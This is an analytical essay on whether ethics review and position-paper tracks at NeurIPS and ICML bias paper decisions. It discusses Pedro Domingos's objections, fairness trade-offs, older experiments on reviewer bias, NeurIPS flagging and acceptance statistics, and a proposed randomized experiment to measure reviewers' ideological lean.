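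The chairs recruited 22 ethics reviewers that year, and the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds. By 2023 the impact requirement had become a checklist question about whether authors had discussed negative impacts, "if appropriate" for the paper. ICML later introduced its own impact statements, according to Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024).

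### Domingos's objection

In December 2020, Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, wrote on Twitter that the ethics-based rejections were alarming and asked how conferences would guard against "ideological biases" in such reviews, GeekWire reported. The exchange soon became a personal quarrel, and his former department publicly criticised his conduct.

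Domingos gave his reasons in an article for The Spectator, *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020). He thought it pointless to make authors discuss the social benefits and harms of a faster algorithm, and pointed out that few other conferences did so. He also argued that learning algorithms are formulas that contain nothing about race or sex. In his view, "debiasing" an algorithm means adding a bias in favour of some groups, which makes it less accurate. For example, a credit-scoring program might reject better applicants so that it accepts as many women as men.

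In a second article, *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (Quillette, 2021), he described the new rules as ideological litmus tests. He called the ban on work intended to cause harm "less controversial", so he was objecting mainly to the phrase "unfair bias". If researchers disagree about what unfair bias is, a reviewer who rejects a paper for reinforcing it is taking a side in that disagreement.

The statistician Andrew Gelman thought Domingos was partly right. In *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made*, he replied that a neutral formula gives biased results when its inputs are biased, and that existing algorithms already reflect human choices. But he agreed that bias depends on the setting, and that attempts to remove it can make things worse. Gelman chose not to discuss the politics of reviewing, so his reply does not answer the question about ethics reviews.

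### Four premises

Domingos claims in his articles that the rules are ideological, but he doesn't explain how reviewers' opinions would bias decisions. To be complete, the argument needs four premises, each of which implies something a conference could check.

| Premise | Prediction | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical judgments rest on contested values | Reviewers who agree on the facts reach different verdicts, in line with their moral views | Reviewers' verdicts compared with their views, recorded beforehand |
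| Reviewers' values lean one way | Most of the committee takes the same side on the questions that papers raise | An anonymous survey of reviewers, including ethics reviewers |
| The errors therefore do not average out | Papers with unwelcome conclusions do worse in every committee | One paper in two versions with opposite results, sent to reviewers at random |
| Vague criteria leave room for those values | The gap shrinks when the criteria are specific | The same experiment with vague and specific review forms |

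Contested values alone would produce only noise, and a lean is needed to produce bias. Take the earlier example of a paper whose quality is exactly at the acceptance cutoff, and suppose that every reviewer either marks it down by 0.5 points for its politics or marks it up by the same amount. If reviewers are evenly divided, the paper keeps its 50% chance of acceptance, although more now depends on who reads it. If four reviewers in five dislike its politics, the average shift is

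**0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3 points**

and the chance falls to 31% with three reviewers and 25% with six.

Ethics review could disadvantage some topics even if reviewers have no ideological lean, because it can block a paper that passed technical review but cannot reverse a technical rejection. An ethically sound paper on a sensitive topic therefore faces a risk of mistaken rejection that a paper on an uncontroversial topic does not. The size of the disadvantage depends on how often ethics reviewers make such mistakes.

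### Contested values and vague criteria

Informed people can disagree about "unfair bias" without anyone making an error. A comment on Gelman's post points to theorems proving that some definitions of fairness cannot hold at the same time except in trivial cases. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a program labels prisoners as high or low risk before a parole hearing.

| | Group A | Group B |
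|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffend | 40% | 30% |
| Share labelled high risk | 50% | 25% |
| Reoffend, among those labelled high risk | 60% | 60% |
| Reoffend, among those labelled low risk | 20% | 20% |
| Labelled high risk, among those who do not reoffend | 33% | 14% |

The labels meet one standard of fairness, because each means the same thing in both groups. But a harmless member of group A is more than twice as likely as one of group B to get the worse label, which violates another standard. An imperfect program cannot meet both standards as long as the groups reoffend at different rates, so a reviewer who has to say whether this program reinforces unfair bias must make a moral choice between them.

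*Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) describes heated debates that extend beyond fairness to what it means to do machine-learning research ethically. Such disagreements do not always follow party lines. In 2015 SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, received a paper on internet censorship that used measurements taken through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. The committee had to weigh consent against the value of exposing censorship. After a long debate, it published the paper with a statement about the ethical controversy on the first page.

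Although *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) is broadly sympathetic to the NeurIPS experiment, it lists political polarisation of the research community among the risks. It also warns that if the procedure is unclear, researchers may come to see its decisions as products of bias or political opinion, and resist it.

In 2020 the criteria were vague. The question on the review form repeated the phrase "unfair bias" from the call for papers without defining it. Littman acknowledged that norms for the impact statements were not yet well established, and expected them to develop over several conferences. The procedure also changed. In February he said that the statements would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, but the conference later told authors to include them in the version for review.

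In *The Ethics Board* (2021), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that a conference could legitimately reject work that violated professional ethics or relied on biased data, but that there is "a fine line" between this and rejecting a paper because one dislikes its findings or research question. Without the criteria, he too could not tell which kind of rejection the four papers had received.

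Vagueness also produces noise. Prunkl and colleagues cite several studies in which boards that review human-subjects research reached very different verdicts, although their task is much narrower than predicting an algorithm's effects on society. At NeurIPS 2021, two committees read the same papers and mostly flagged different ones. Their flags should have overlapped more if the reviewers had all been applying one ideology, though that much noise could still hide a modest shared lean.

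### Can ethical judgment be rigorous?

Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, rejected the assumption that ethical assessment is mere opinion. She argued that qualitative methods are rigorous in their own way and that ethical assessments can be generalised. She thought critics such as Domingos dismiss this work because they lack the skills for it. In qualitative research, rigour usually means defining categories in writing, having several people apply them separately, and checking how often they agree.

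*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) shows that trained people using an explicit scheme can agree reasonably well on questions that seem highly subjective. Six researchers annotated 100 papers by hand, with two of them working independently on each of 40 papers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.79 on how far a paper discussed negative effects and 0.60 on how well it justified its work by a social need, but only 0.45 on the full list of values it promoted.

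This answers the charge that ethical assessments must be arbitrary, but agreement cannot rule out a shared bias, since two annotators might agree because they have the same politics. The annotators also had an easier task than ethics reviewers in one respect, because deciding whether a paper discusses harm is simpler than deciding whether the harm should prevent publication. Chowdhury's reply is therefore a good reason to give ethics reviewers written categories and measure their agreement, but it doesn't show whether their values lean one way.

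### The case for weighing harm

Supporters of the rule argued that a conference also makes a choice when it ignores harm. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) presented the new measures as a recognition that existing research norms had failed to address the effects of AI research. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, told VentureBeat that industry turns research into products so fast that researchers need to think about its uses early. She mentioned a comment-writing algorithm, published at a conference the year before, that could spread misinformation.

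Prunkl and colleagues add that the people who invent a technique are well placed to foresee its applications and know its technical limits. An early warning gives other researchers time to work on safeguards and governments time to write rules. Authors have little reason to volunteer such warnings, because papers routinely stress benefits and employers may have commercial reasons to play down risks, but a requirement would at least make the warnings harder to omit.

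Roger Grosse, a researcher at the Vector Institute in Toronto, objected for different reasons from Domingos. He expected the policy to trivialise important issues and thought social impact should be left to specialists. Raji replied that this attitude reflects a misunderstanding of a researcher's responsibility.

Reviewers have strong reasons to consider harm, but they may not be able to predict it well enough to justify rejecting papers over it. The later uses of a general method are hard to foresee, even for social scientists who study them. A conference also sees the work only after it is finished, so a rejection withholds recognition but does not undo the research. Reviewers can more reliably judge harm done during the research itself, such as collecting people's data without consent, because they can check what the authors did.

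One supporter's remark shows how much may depend on a reviewer's outlook. Joseph Redmon, who co-created a widely used system for detecting objects in images, gave up computer vision because of its possible dangers. He told colleagues that virtually no facial recognition research would get published if the field took broader impacts seriously. He may be right about the dangers, but an ethics reviewer who applied this standard would reject nearly every paper on the subject, while another reviewer might see the same research as a way to find missing children.

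### Do technical criteria carry values too?

A third reply is that reviewing was not neutral before 2020. Birhane and colleagues examined the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality that the authors presented as desirable.

| Feature | Share of papers |
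|---|---|
| Promotes performance | 96% |
| Promotes generalisation to new cases | 89% |
| Promotes efficiency | 84% |
| Promotes novelty | 77% |
| Mentions no social need | 68% |
| Rigorously connects the work to a social need | 4% |
| Mentions no possible negative effects | 98% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Birhane and colleagues argue that even the technical values are politically charged, because researchers define them in ways that favour those who already have power. The share of papers with ties to large technology companies more than tripled between the two periods, to 66%. If reviewers reward results that only large companies can afford to produce, they favour those companies, whether or not they intend to.

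The study gives good evidence about what successful papers emphasise but weaker evidence about reviewing, because it includes no rejected papers or reviews and its sample depended on citations as much as on acceptance. Authors might leave out social effects because reviewers dislike discussion of them, or because there is little to say about the social effects of a faster optimisation method. The claim that technical values concentrate power is based on the researchers' interpretation of the texts, not on the percentages.

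Birhane and colleagues count anything considered desirable in research as a value, including accuracy. Researchers of all political opinions want an algorithm to be accurate, but they may disagree about what a fair parole system looks like. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach to other parts of computer science and also lists performance and simplicity alongside ethics and societal implications. Such a list is useful for describing papers, but it does not separate values that reviewers share from those they dispute.

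The reply does refute the claim that dropping ethics review would leave a process free of values. Deciding that harm doesn't count is a moral judgment, and so is deciding how much a small gain in accuracy is worth. But a new ethical criterion wouldn't necessarily cancel whatever slant the technical criteria have. It might cancel part of that slant, add to it, or affect different papers.

Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told GeekWire that considering the ethical impact of AI research is "absolutely essential". He also said it was hard to dispute what Domingos had observed about online attacks and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas. A conference could address both concerns by keeping its ethics review and protecting people who criticise it.

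Etzioni's second point suggests that the effect would be hard to measure. If junior researchers avoid a question because they fear the reaction, as Domingos believes, they never submit papers on it. Acceptance rates would then look fair even if the pressure were severe.

### Do reviewers lean one way?

The best-known survey on this subject comes from social psychology. For *Diversity of the Mind*, Inbar and Lammers (2012) invited everyone on the discussion list of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology to describe their politics. Of those who replied, 85% called themselves liberal, 9% moderate and 6% conservative. People chose whether to answer, so the exact figures are uncertain, but self-selection is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance. In *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*, Duarte, Crawford and colleagues (2015) argue that this imbalance can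 weaken the field's research, for example when researchers build liberal values into their work without noticing.

There seems to be no comparable survey of machine-learning reviewers. Social psychologists are a poor substitute because NeurIPS reviewers come from many countries, where "liberal" has different meanings, and many work in industry. Anecdotal evidence suggests that the field is divided. Domingos reported plenty of support in a Twitter poll that he admitted was unscientific. He also cited a letter in which dozens of computer science professors asked their professional society to oppose repressive actions against scientific debate.

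The ethics reviewers matter more for this premise than the committee as a whole. There were only 22 of them in 2020, and the organisers had picked them for expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness. People who choose to study fairness may well care about it more than their colleagues do, just as people who study security worry more about attacks. That would be a reason to expect an ideological lean among the reviewers, but no one has measured it, and their expertise could equally make them more careful to object only when justified.

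### Experiments on reviewers in psychology

The most detailed experiment tested loyalty to a theory rather than to a political side. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal to judge a short paper and received 67 reviews. The paper described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their own interest in it. Critics of behaviourism said it did, and behaviourists firmly denied it. Mahoney kept the introduction and methods the same and varied what followed. One group of reviewers saw results that supported behaviourism, while another saw the same graphs with two labels swapped, so the results contradicted it.

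| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | Results suit the reviewers' theory | Results contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 |

A recommendation of 2 meant acceptance after major revisions, and a recommendation of 4 meant acceptance after minor ones. All the differences except the first were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise because each group had only about 13 reviewers.

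The most telling result came from an accidental mistake in the methods section of both versions, which gave a number of children that could not be divided equally into three groups and did not match the data. Only 25% of the reviewers who liked the results noticed the mistake, compared with 71% of those who did not. A committee that reads this way will miss faults in papers whose results it likes that it would catch in others. This can happen even when each reviewer is being reasonable, since someone with good reasons to believe a theory may look harder at a paper that contradicts it.

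Two other groups of reviewers saw ambiguous results with a discussion section that interpreted them for or against behaviourism. The interpretation made no significant difference, and reviewers mostly rejected both versions. In this experiment, then, they reacted to the findings and not to the authors' stated opinion. Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for, and had no comparison group of anti-behaviourists as a check. Agreement between reviewers' recommendations was also poor, at 0.30, although they had predicted 0.72.

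In an earlier experiment on politics, Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz (1975) sent more and less liberal reviewers a brief report comparing the psychological well-being of student activists and other students. The report had two versions, which differed only in which group came out healthier in the results and discussion. Reviewers' politics sometimes affected whether they thought the report publishable, but mostly did not affect their ratings on specific criteria of scientific quality.

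The contrast supports the fourth premise, since the overall verdict left more room for opinion than the individual criteria did. Mahoney's results are less encouraging because his reviewers did change their ratings of the methods. Specific criteria probably help, but the two studies do not show how much.

Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985) came closest to the situation at NeurIPS because they studied ethics boards. They sent hypothetical research proposals to university boards, which rejected proposals on politically sensitive questions more often than others. Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (1993) cite their paper among the criticisms that such boards screen research too strictly, at the expense of sound research. However, these boards review studies before they take place, and a proposed study of people in a sensitive setting can create risks that a finished paper on an algorithm does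 not.

All three experiments are at least forty years old. In *Political Bias is Tenacious*, Ditto and colleagues (2015) draw on more recent research about how people evaluate evidence and conclude that knowledge and intelligence do not necessarily protect people from bias. Skilled people may be better at defending what they already believe. This applies to both ethics specialists and their technical critics.

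### How much carries over to technical papers?

Most machine-learning papers contain little that a reviewer could judge politically. A proof that an algorithm converges, for example, favors neither the left nor the right. Two-thirds of the papers that Birhane and colleagues studied mentioned no social need. Those papers predate the 2020 rule on impact statements, which give reviewers something political to react to even in a technical paper. The effect should be small where authors can write that the topic does not apply.

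The risk is greater for research on fairness, surveillance, content moderation or the social effects of AI, where the result itself may please one side. The Abramowitz experiment is a reasonable guide to such papers, and its findings suggest that bias would mainly affect the overall score and the area chair's decision, which depend on general judgment. A study of average acceptance rates across a whole conference would probably miss the effect, because most of the papers would be on other topics.

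Mahoney's result should apply more widely, because researchers in every field have theoretical loyalties. A reviewer who has spent a decade on one family of methods may scrutinize a paper that declares those methods obsolete more closely than usual. Such a bias may be more common than political bias, but removing ethical criteria from the review form would not reduce it.

### Hostility or lack of expertise?

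A bad review of a paper on a contested subject may look political when the reviewer just did not understand the paper. For example, some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, complain that conferences have few reviewers qualified to judge their work, and that the reviews they get are poor and focus on distractions. They also cite slow reviewing and their own inexperience in writing the kind of paper that conferences accept as problems. One of them worries that alignment researchers form cliques that ignore outside concerns, which is a reason to want outside reviewers despite their faults.

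Reviewers can show this bias without being hostile. At ACL 2023, for example, reviewers who did not know the language a paper studied were less likely to judge it sound. Ignorance alone may therefore lower a paper's scores, and papers in new or unusual fields will be affected most.

If reviewers misjudge papers because they are unqualified, they should do so whatever a paper concludes, and the problem should fade when specialists take over. If they are hostile, they should be harsh only when they dislike the conclusion, and specialists may be just as hostile. Abramowitz and colleagues recruited both specialists and non-specialists and recorded the politics of both groups, so their design could distinguish between the two explanations.

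A conference could test for ideological bias using a paper on whether a debiasing method improves loan decisions. It would record reviewers' views in advance, then send both specialists and non-specialists versions with identical methods but opposite results. If non-specialists gave both versions low scores, the organisers would need to match reviewers to papers by expertise more closely. If specialists favoured one result, closer matching could increase the bias, because specialists in a disputed subject have often already taken a side.

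## What do ethics reviews and position papers show about ideological bias?

NeurIPS has rejected very few papers on ethical grounds. When two of its committees independently chose papers for ethics review, their choices hardly overlapped, so chance played a large part in which papers were selected. No conference is known to have recorded its reviewers' moral or political views, so it is unknown whether ideology also played a part.

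### The record from 2020 to 2023

In 2020 a paper went to ethics review only if a reviewer had flagged it and its technical reviews were strong. Thirteen papers met both criteria, according to the program chairs' account quoted in Fortnow's *The Ethics Board*. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly.

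The NeurIPS 2021 chairs sent every flagged paper to ethics review, even those with little chance of acceptance, so that all their authors would get advice. They meant the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive", as Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. The chairs rejected one paper in the main track on ethical grounds, because its authors could not have made the necessary changes before the final version was due. They accepted eight others on conditions, which all eight met. A separate track for datasets rejected one more paper, partly for ethical reasons.

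| Year | Main-track papers flagged | Share of submissions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 (strong papers only) | about 0.1% | 4 |
| 2021 | 265 | 2.9% | 1 |
| 2022 | 362 | 3.5% | no count published |
| 2023 | 395 | 3.2% | no count published |

The first two rows are hard to compare, because most of the papers flagged in 2021 would have failed on technical grounds. NeurIPS accepted about 42 of the flagged papers. Ethical objections therefore stopped roughly one in 43 of those that were otherwise good enough to accept, compared with four in 13 the year before. The chairs had become more lenient, or reviewers were flagging milder problems, or both.

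The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023). *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report, gives the number of flagged main-track papers in 2022 as 419, and the reason for the difference is unclear. For 115 of those papers, the reviewer had not named a specific concern. The ethics chairs checked all 115 and found no apparent problem in 103. In the datasets track, they confirmed problems in 31 of 81 flagged papers and considered four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

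NeurIPS reviewers flagged 122 papers for discrimination, bias or fairness in 2023, up from 47 in 2022. A reviewer's politics seems most likely to matter in this category. NeurIPS described the rate as nearly triple that of 2022, but it was 2.2 times as high after adjusting for the growth in submissions. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without choosing an area, but the 2023 form required them to choose at least one. Flags in the other six areas that appeared in both years rose by a factor of 1.7, so the new form probably explains much of the increase, though not all of it. The rest could reflect more papers on fairness, worse papers or more sensitive reviewers.

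### The rules now

NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) gave ethics reviewers more specific instructions than before. It told them to treat a flag as a claim to "validate or disprove", and asked them to consider whether a concern depended on cultural context and might not apply worldwide. The 2022 chairs had also faced this problem. They decided not to require approval from institutional review boards, the committees that vet research on people, because access to them varies so much between countries.

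In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the main reviews as the only process for deciding whether to accept a paper. Ethics reviewers advise the program committee and suggest changes. The committee may still reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics, but the organisers expect this to be rare. In past cases, they invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

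These rules remove most of the disadvantage that sensitive papers faced in 2020, when a flagged paper needed a second approval. However, ordinary reviewers must also consider the code of ethics when they judge a paper. A reviewer who objects to a paper's politics can lower its score without flagging it, and a resulting rejection would not appear in any count of ethics-based rejections.

### Which papers get flagged

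The two-committee experiment of 2021 offers the best test of how consistently reviewers flag papers. Of the 882 duplicated papers, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, with three in common. If each had picked its papers by lot, the expected overlap would have been

**23 × 22 ÷ 882 = 0.6 papers**

If papers had been flagged at random, the two committees would have flagged three or more of the same papers only about 2% of the time, so reviewers were probably responding to something in the papers themselves. But 39 of the 42 flagged papers were flagged by only one committee. When one committee flagged a paper, the chance that the other flagged it too was about one in seven.

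By the measure used earlier for acceptances, the committees agreed on flags 11% better than chance, compared with 35% for acceptances. The difference is partly because flags are rare, since the same committees did about as badly (8%) at picking papers for talks, which are also rare. Reviewers within a committee seldom agreed either. Only eight papers in the whole conference had flags from more than one reviewer.

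It would be a mistake to conclude that reviewers had no shared slant. Suppose 40 of the 882 papers are on a politically sensitive topic, and each committee flags a quarter of those and 12 of the remaining 842. Each committee then flags 22 papers, and a sensitive paper is about 18 times as likely as any other to get a flag. The expected overlap is still tiny:

**40 × 0.25² + 842 × (12 ÷ 842)² = 2.7 papers**

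This is close to the three that NeurIPS observed. A strong tendency to flag one topic can therefore coexist with much noise. Such a tendency would not necessarily be unfair, since research on surveillance may raise more ethical problems than research on optimisation.

Bengio and colleagues were more worried about the papers that reviewers missed. Late in the process, the program chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers that used datasets withdrawn for ethical reasons, and others on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. The 2022 chairs ran a similar search. A keyword search reduces noise because it treats all papers containing the same words alike. It can also introduce bias, because whoever picks the keywords decides which subjects get extra scrutiny. That risk is small for a list of withdrawn datasets but larger for a word such as "surveillance".

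### Do ethics reviewers agree with each other?

In 2021, 202 flagged papers received two ethics reviews. Both reviewers ticked the box for "no issue" on 35% of these papers, neither did on 39%, and they disagreed on 26%. If they had ticked it equally often but at random, they would have disagreed on about 50%, so their agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Reviewers agreed less about whether authors had acknowledged the issue. They disagreed on 35% of papers, compared with 46% expected from random answers, so their agreement was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. Both estimates assume the two reviewers answered independently, although they could take part in the same discussion.

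Ethics reviewers agreed fairly well about whether a paper had a problem, but poorly about whether its authors had done enough to address it. The second question had no clear standard, and Bengio and colleagues recommend better guidance on both. Clearer guidance would reduce noise, but it would reduce bias only if it were neutral. Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness, although reviewers flagged only 34 papers for concerns in that area. If fairness specialists tend to share a political outlook, some of their agreement may reflect it.

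### Why did flagged papers do worse?

In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of the papers flagged for ethics review, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. It accepted about 42 of the 265 flagged papers, roughly 26 fewer than it would have at the overall rate. Official rejection on ethical grounds accounts for only one paper in that difference.

Withdrawals explain little of the gap in acceptance rates between papers flagged for ethics review and other papers. Authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers and 20% of the others, but among papers that were not withdrawn, about 23% of flagged papers and 32% of the others were accepted. Paper quality is a more promising explanation. Some reviewers flagged a paper because they disliked it, for example for presenting its results badly. Others suspected plagiarism, which the form wrongly listed as a matter for ethics review. Authors who fail to explain where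 their data came from may also be careless in other ways.

The timing is also evidence against punishment by the ethics reviewers, who read a paper only after the ordinary reviewers had scored and flagged it and so could not have affected those first scores. However, the reviewer who raised the flag could have lowered the paper's score for the same objection, and an area chair could have given the flag some weight in a close decision.

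A better comparison would use the 39 duplicated papers that only one committee flagged. The two copies of each paper were identical, so if the flagged copies did worse, the papers' quality could not be the reason. But a reviewer who disliked a paper might have both flagged it and scored it low, so a gap would not prove that the flag caused it. Bengio and colleagues do not report this comparison, and with 39 pairs it could detect only a large effect.

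### What ethics reviewers ask for

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers, and 231 statements in which authors discussed their work's potential harms. They sorted the reviews by the problems raised and what the ethics reviewers wanted authors to do.

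| Feature of the ethics review | Share of the 96 reviews |
|---|---|
| Raises a policy issue, such as missing documents on research with people | 22% |
| Raises another issue, such as discrimination, privacy or a dubious dataset | 70% |
| Recommends adding material | 67% |
| Recommends removing material | 6% |

Policy issues leave little room for ideology, because reviewers can check whether a paper documents its approval. The second group of issues, which is much larger, requires moral judgment. One ethics reviewer feared that an image-generation method could promote racially biased standards of beauty. Another thought that voice-conversion technology could help white supremacists harass people. A third advised authors to drop their experiments on predicting attractiveness, because attractiveness is "not a question devoid of politics". Another reviewer might have considered the same experiments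 a routine benchmark.

Most of the requests were mild, however. Ethics reviewers usually asked for another paragraph on risks or more detail about the data, and authors who replied were always willing to adopt at least some suggestions. In 15% of the reviews, the reviewer attributed the problem to the wider field, and some gave this as a reason not to hold it against a single paper. Two recommended accepting papers for this reason, and one of those papers used disputed but common datasets.

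The authors' statements also count against Domingos's description of the rules as an ideological litmus test, at least for 2021, because authors could evidently get a paper accepted without professing much concern about its effects. Statements had become optional that year, and two-thirds of accepted papers had none. In the sample of 231 statements, authors claimed in 18 that theoretical work has no social impact, and they proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 26.

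The sample is badly incomplete for detecting bias because it lacks the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers, whose authors had not opted to release them. If ethics reviewers were harsh towards some political views, their harshest reviews would probably be among the unreleased ones. Liu and colleagues also state that in 2020 the conference could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds, but the program chairs' account of the four rejections that year contradicts this.

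### Judging an argument one disagrees with

Position papers put reviewers' opinions to a more direct test, since their authors argue openly for what the field should do. ICML invited them in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025 with a separate track that had its own chairs, program committee and criteria. The criteria that ICML published in 2024 already included the sentence "The reviewer need not agree with the stated position." The later calls from NeurIPS for 2025, NeurIPS for 2026 and ICML for 2026 compare as follows:

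| | NeurIPS 2025 | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | A compelling position likely to start a useful discussion | A new and rigorous contribution to a current debate | A compelling position that is non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable |
| Tells reviewers they need not agree | Yes | No, but the track "aims at pluralism" | Yes |
| Discussion of opposing views | Where relevant | Encouraged | Required |

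Telling reviewers to set aside whether they agree with a paper is sensible and easy, but there appears to be no experiment on whether it changes their scores. Mahoney's experiment is somewhat encouraging, because his reviewers hardly reacted to a discussion section that argued against their theory.

Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), who chaired the first NeurIPS position paper track, described its criteria in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* as more subjective than researchers were used to. For example, to assess "discussion potential," reviewers must predict how other people will react, even if they have put aside their own disagreement. They could mark an unpopular view down because they expect it to cause a quarrel, or up because they are sure it will get attention. The 2026 track emphasizes well-argued papers, which reviewers can judge from the text itself, so such predictions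 should have less influence.

ICML's requirement that a position be falsifiable may also give reviewers grounds to reject moral arguments. Evidence can refute the claim that facial recognition makes more errors on some groups, but evidence alone cannot refute the claim that the police should never use it. A strict reviewer could reject every moral argument on this basis, while a less even-handed one could apply the rule only to conclusions they dislike. But the section on opposing views that ICML requires gives reviewers something specific to check, whichever side the author takes.

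### The first year at NeurIPS

The 2025 track received 657 submissions. The chairs desk-rejected 140 after checking each a second time. Withdrawals left 496 papers for full consideration, and the conference accepted 40 of these, or about 8%. NeurIPS (2025) explained that it wanted to give a few papers more publicity and help with presentation. It acknowledged complaints that accepting so few papers limited the diversity of viewpoints, and recommended a higher acceptance rate.

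Such a low rate also makes each acceptance depend more on luck, as in the 2021 experiment. If reviewers of position papers are no more consistent than that year's committees, a second committee would have rejected between 63% and 89% of the 40 papers.

The review process had other weaknesses. NeurIPS (2026) later reported that about 35% of reviewers did not respond, so the chairs had to find emergency reviewers and postpone the decisions. Authors also could not write a rebuttal. NeurIPS's *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025) explains that rebuttals usually clear up misunderstandings about experiments, which position papers seldom contain, and that debate about opinions should take place in public. The chairs were also concerned that rebuttals can be biased and let authors bully reviewers. Authors could instead report misconduct and comment on their reviews in a survey. This protected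 reviewers, but authors could not directly answer a hostile reviewer who had misrepresented their argument.

Many people thought the track was biased against technical topics. The 2026 chairs accept that the reviewers' expertise may have been lopsided, but they point out that some technical papers belonged in the main program. More varied reviewers would help whether the cause was hostility or a lack of expertise.

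For 2026, the track recruited reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks, brought back discussion between authors and reviewers, and aimed for an acceptance rate closer to that of the other tracks. Reviewers who miss the deadline can now expect the conference to withhold the reviews of their own papers, even those in another track. Submissions rose to 969, but the conference desk-rejected 178 of them for breaking its rule against AI-written text (NeurIPS, 2026).

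Nobody can detect a political lean from the list of accepted position papers. If all 40 papers accepted in 2025 had taken a side on disputed political questions, and equally good submissions had been evenly divided, a fair committee could easily have accepted anywhere from 14 to 26 papers from one side by chance. Many position papers have no clear political side, so the range would be even wider as a share of the papers that do. An unbalanced list might also reflect what people submitted.

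### A direct test

The test outlined earlier, which gives reviewers with known views one of two opposite versions of a paper, could run alongside reviewer recruitment, like ICML's 2020 experiment on earlier rejections. It would have six steps:

1. Months before the experiment, outside researchers survey the reviewers' views. They ask about specific disputes, such as whether lenders should accept men and women at equal rates, instead of asking for political labels.
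2. The researchers write several short papers in two versions with the same introduction, data description and methods but opposite results. Some papers concern political disputes and others purely technical ones.
3. Specialists who do not know the purpose of the study check that the two versions are equally sound.
4. The researchers plant the same mistake in both versions, following Mahoney's accidental one.
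5. They assign each reviewer one version at random, separately within each political group and level of expertise. Half the reviewers get a form with specific criteria and half a form with general ones.
6. They compare overall scores, marks for methods, ethics flags and how often reviewers notice the mistake.

The two versions may still differ slightly in quality, but the design can correct for that. Call the two results X and Y. Let *q* be any real advantage of version X, and let *b* be the extra score that reviewers give a paper whose result they welcome. Reviewers who favour X will then score version X higher than version Y by *q* + *b*, and reviewers who favour Y will score it higher by *q* − *b*. Half the difference between these gaps is *b*.

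A positive *b* shows that reviewers' views affect their scores. As before, these effects add up to a bias only if the committee leans one way:

**committee's bias towards X = b × (share who favour X − share who favour Y)**

The survey and the experiment are both necessary, because neither provides both parts of this product.

The required number of reviewers is manageable. The table assumes that single scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

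| Size of *b* to detect | Reviewers needed, evenly divided | Reviewers needed, divided four to one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 125 | 195 |
| 0.3 points | 350 | 545 |
| 0.2 points | 785 | 1,225 |

ICML had nearly 18,000 reviewers in 2026, so even the largest of these samples would include only about 7% of them. There are fewer ethics reviewers, but the 396 who volunteered for NeurIPS in 2023 would have been enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 points if all had taken part and been evenly divided. Comparing the two review forms, or specialists with non-specialists, would require larger samples because each group would supply only part of the data.

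A reviewer may also have good reason to distrust a result if earlier research points the other way. The technical papers show how much reviewers favour results they expected when politics is not involved. Asking reviewers in the first survey which result they expect, as well as which they would welcome, would further separate expectation from preference. The planted mistake would show whether reviewers check welcome results less carefully, even if their doubts about other results are reasonable.

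The practical objections are harder to answer. Political views are sensitive, and in some countries a leak could endanger reviewers, so only the outside researchers should hold the answers. The people with the strongest views may refuse to take part. Reviewers would also spend time on invented papers, and the organisers would have to get their consent in advance without revealing the exact purpose, then explain it afterwards.

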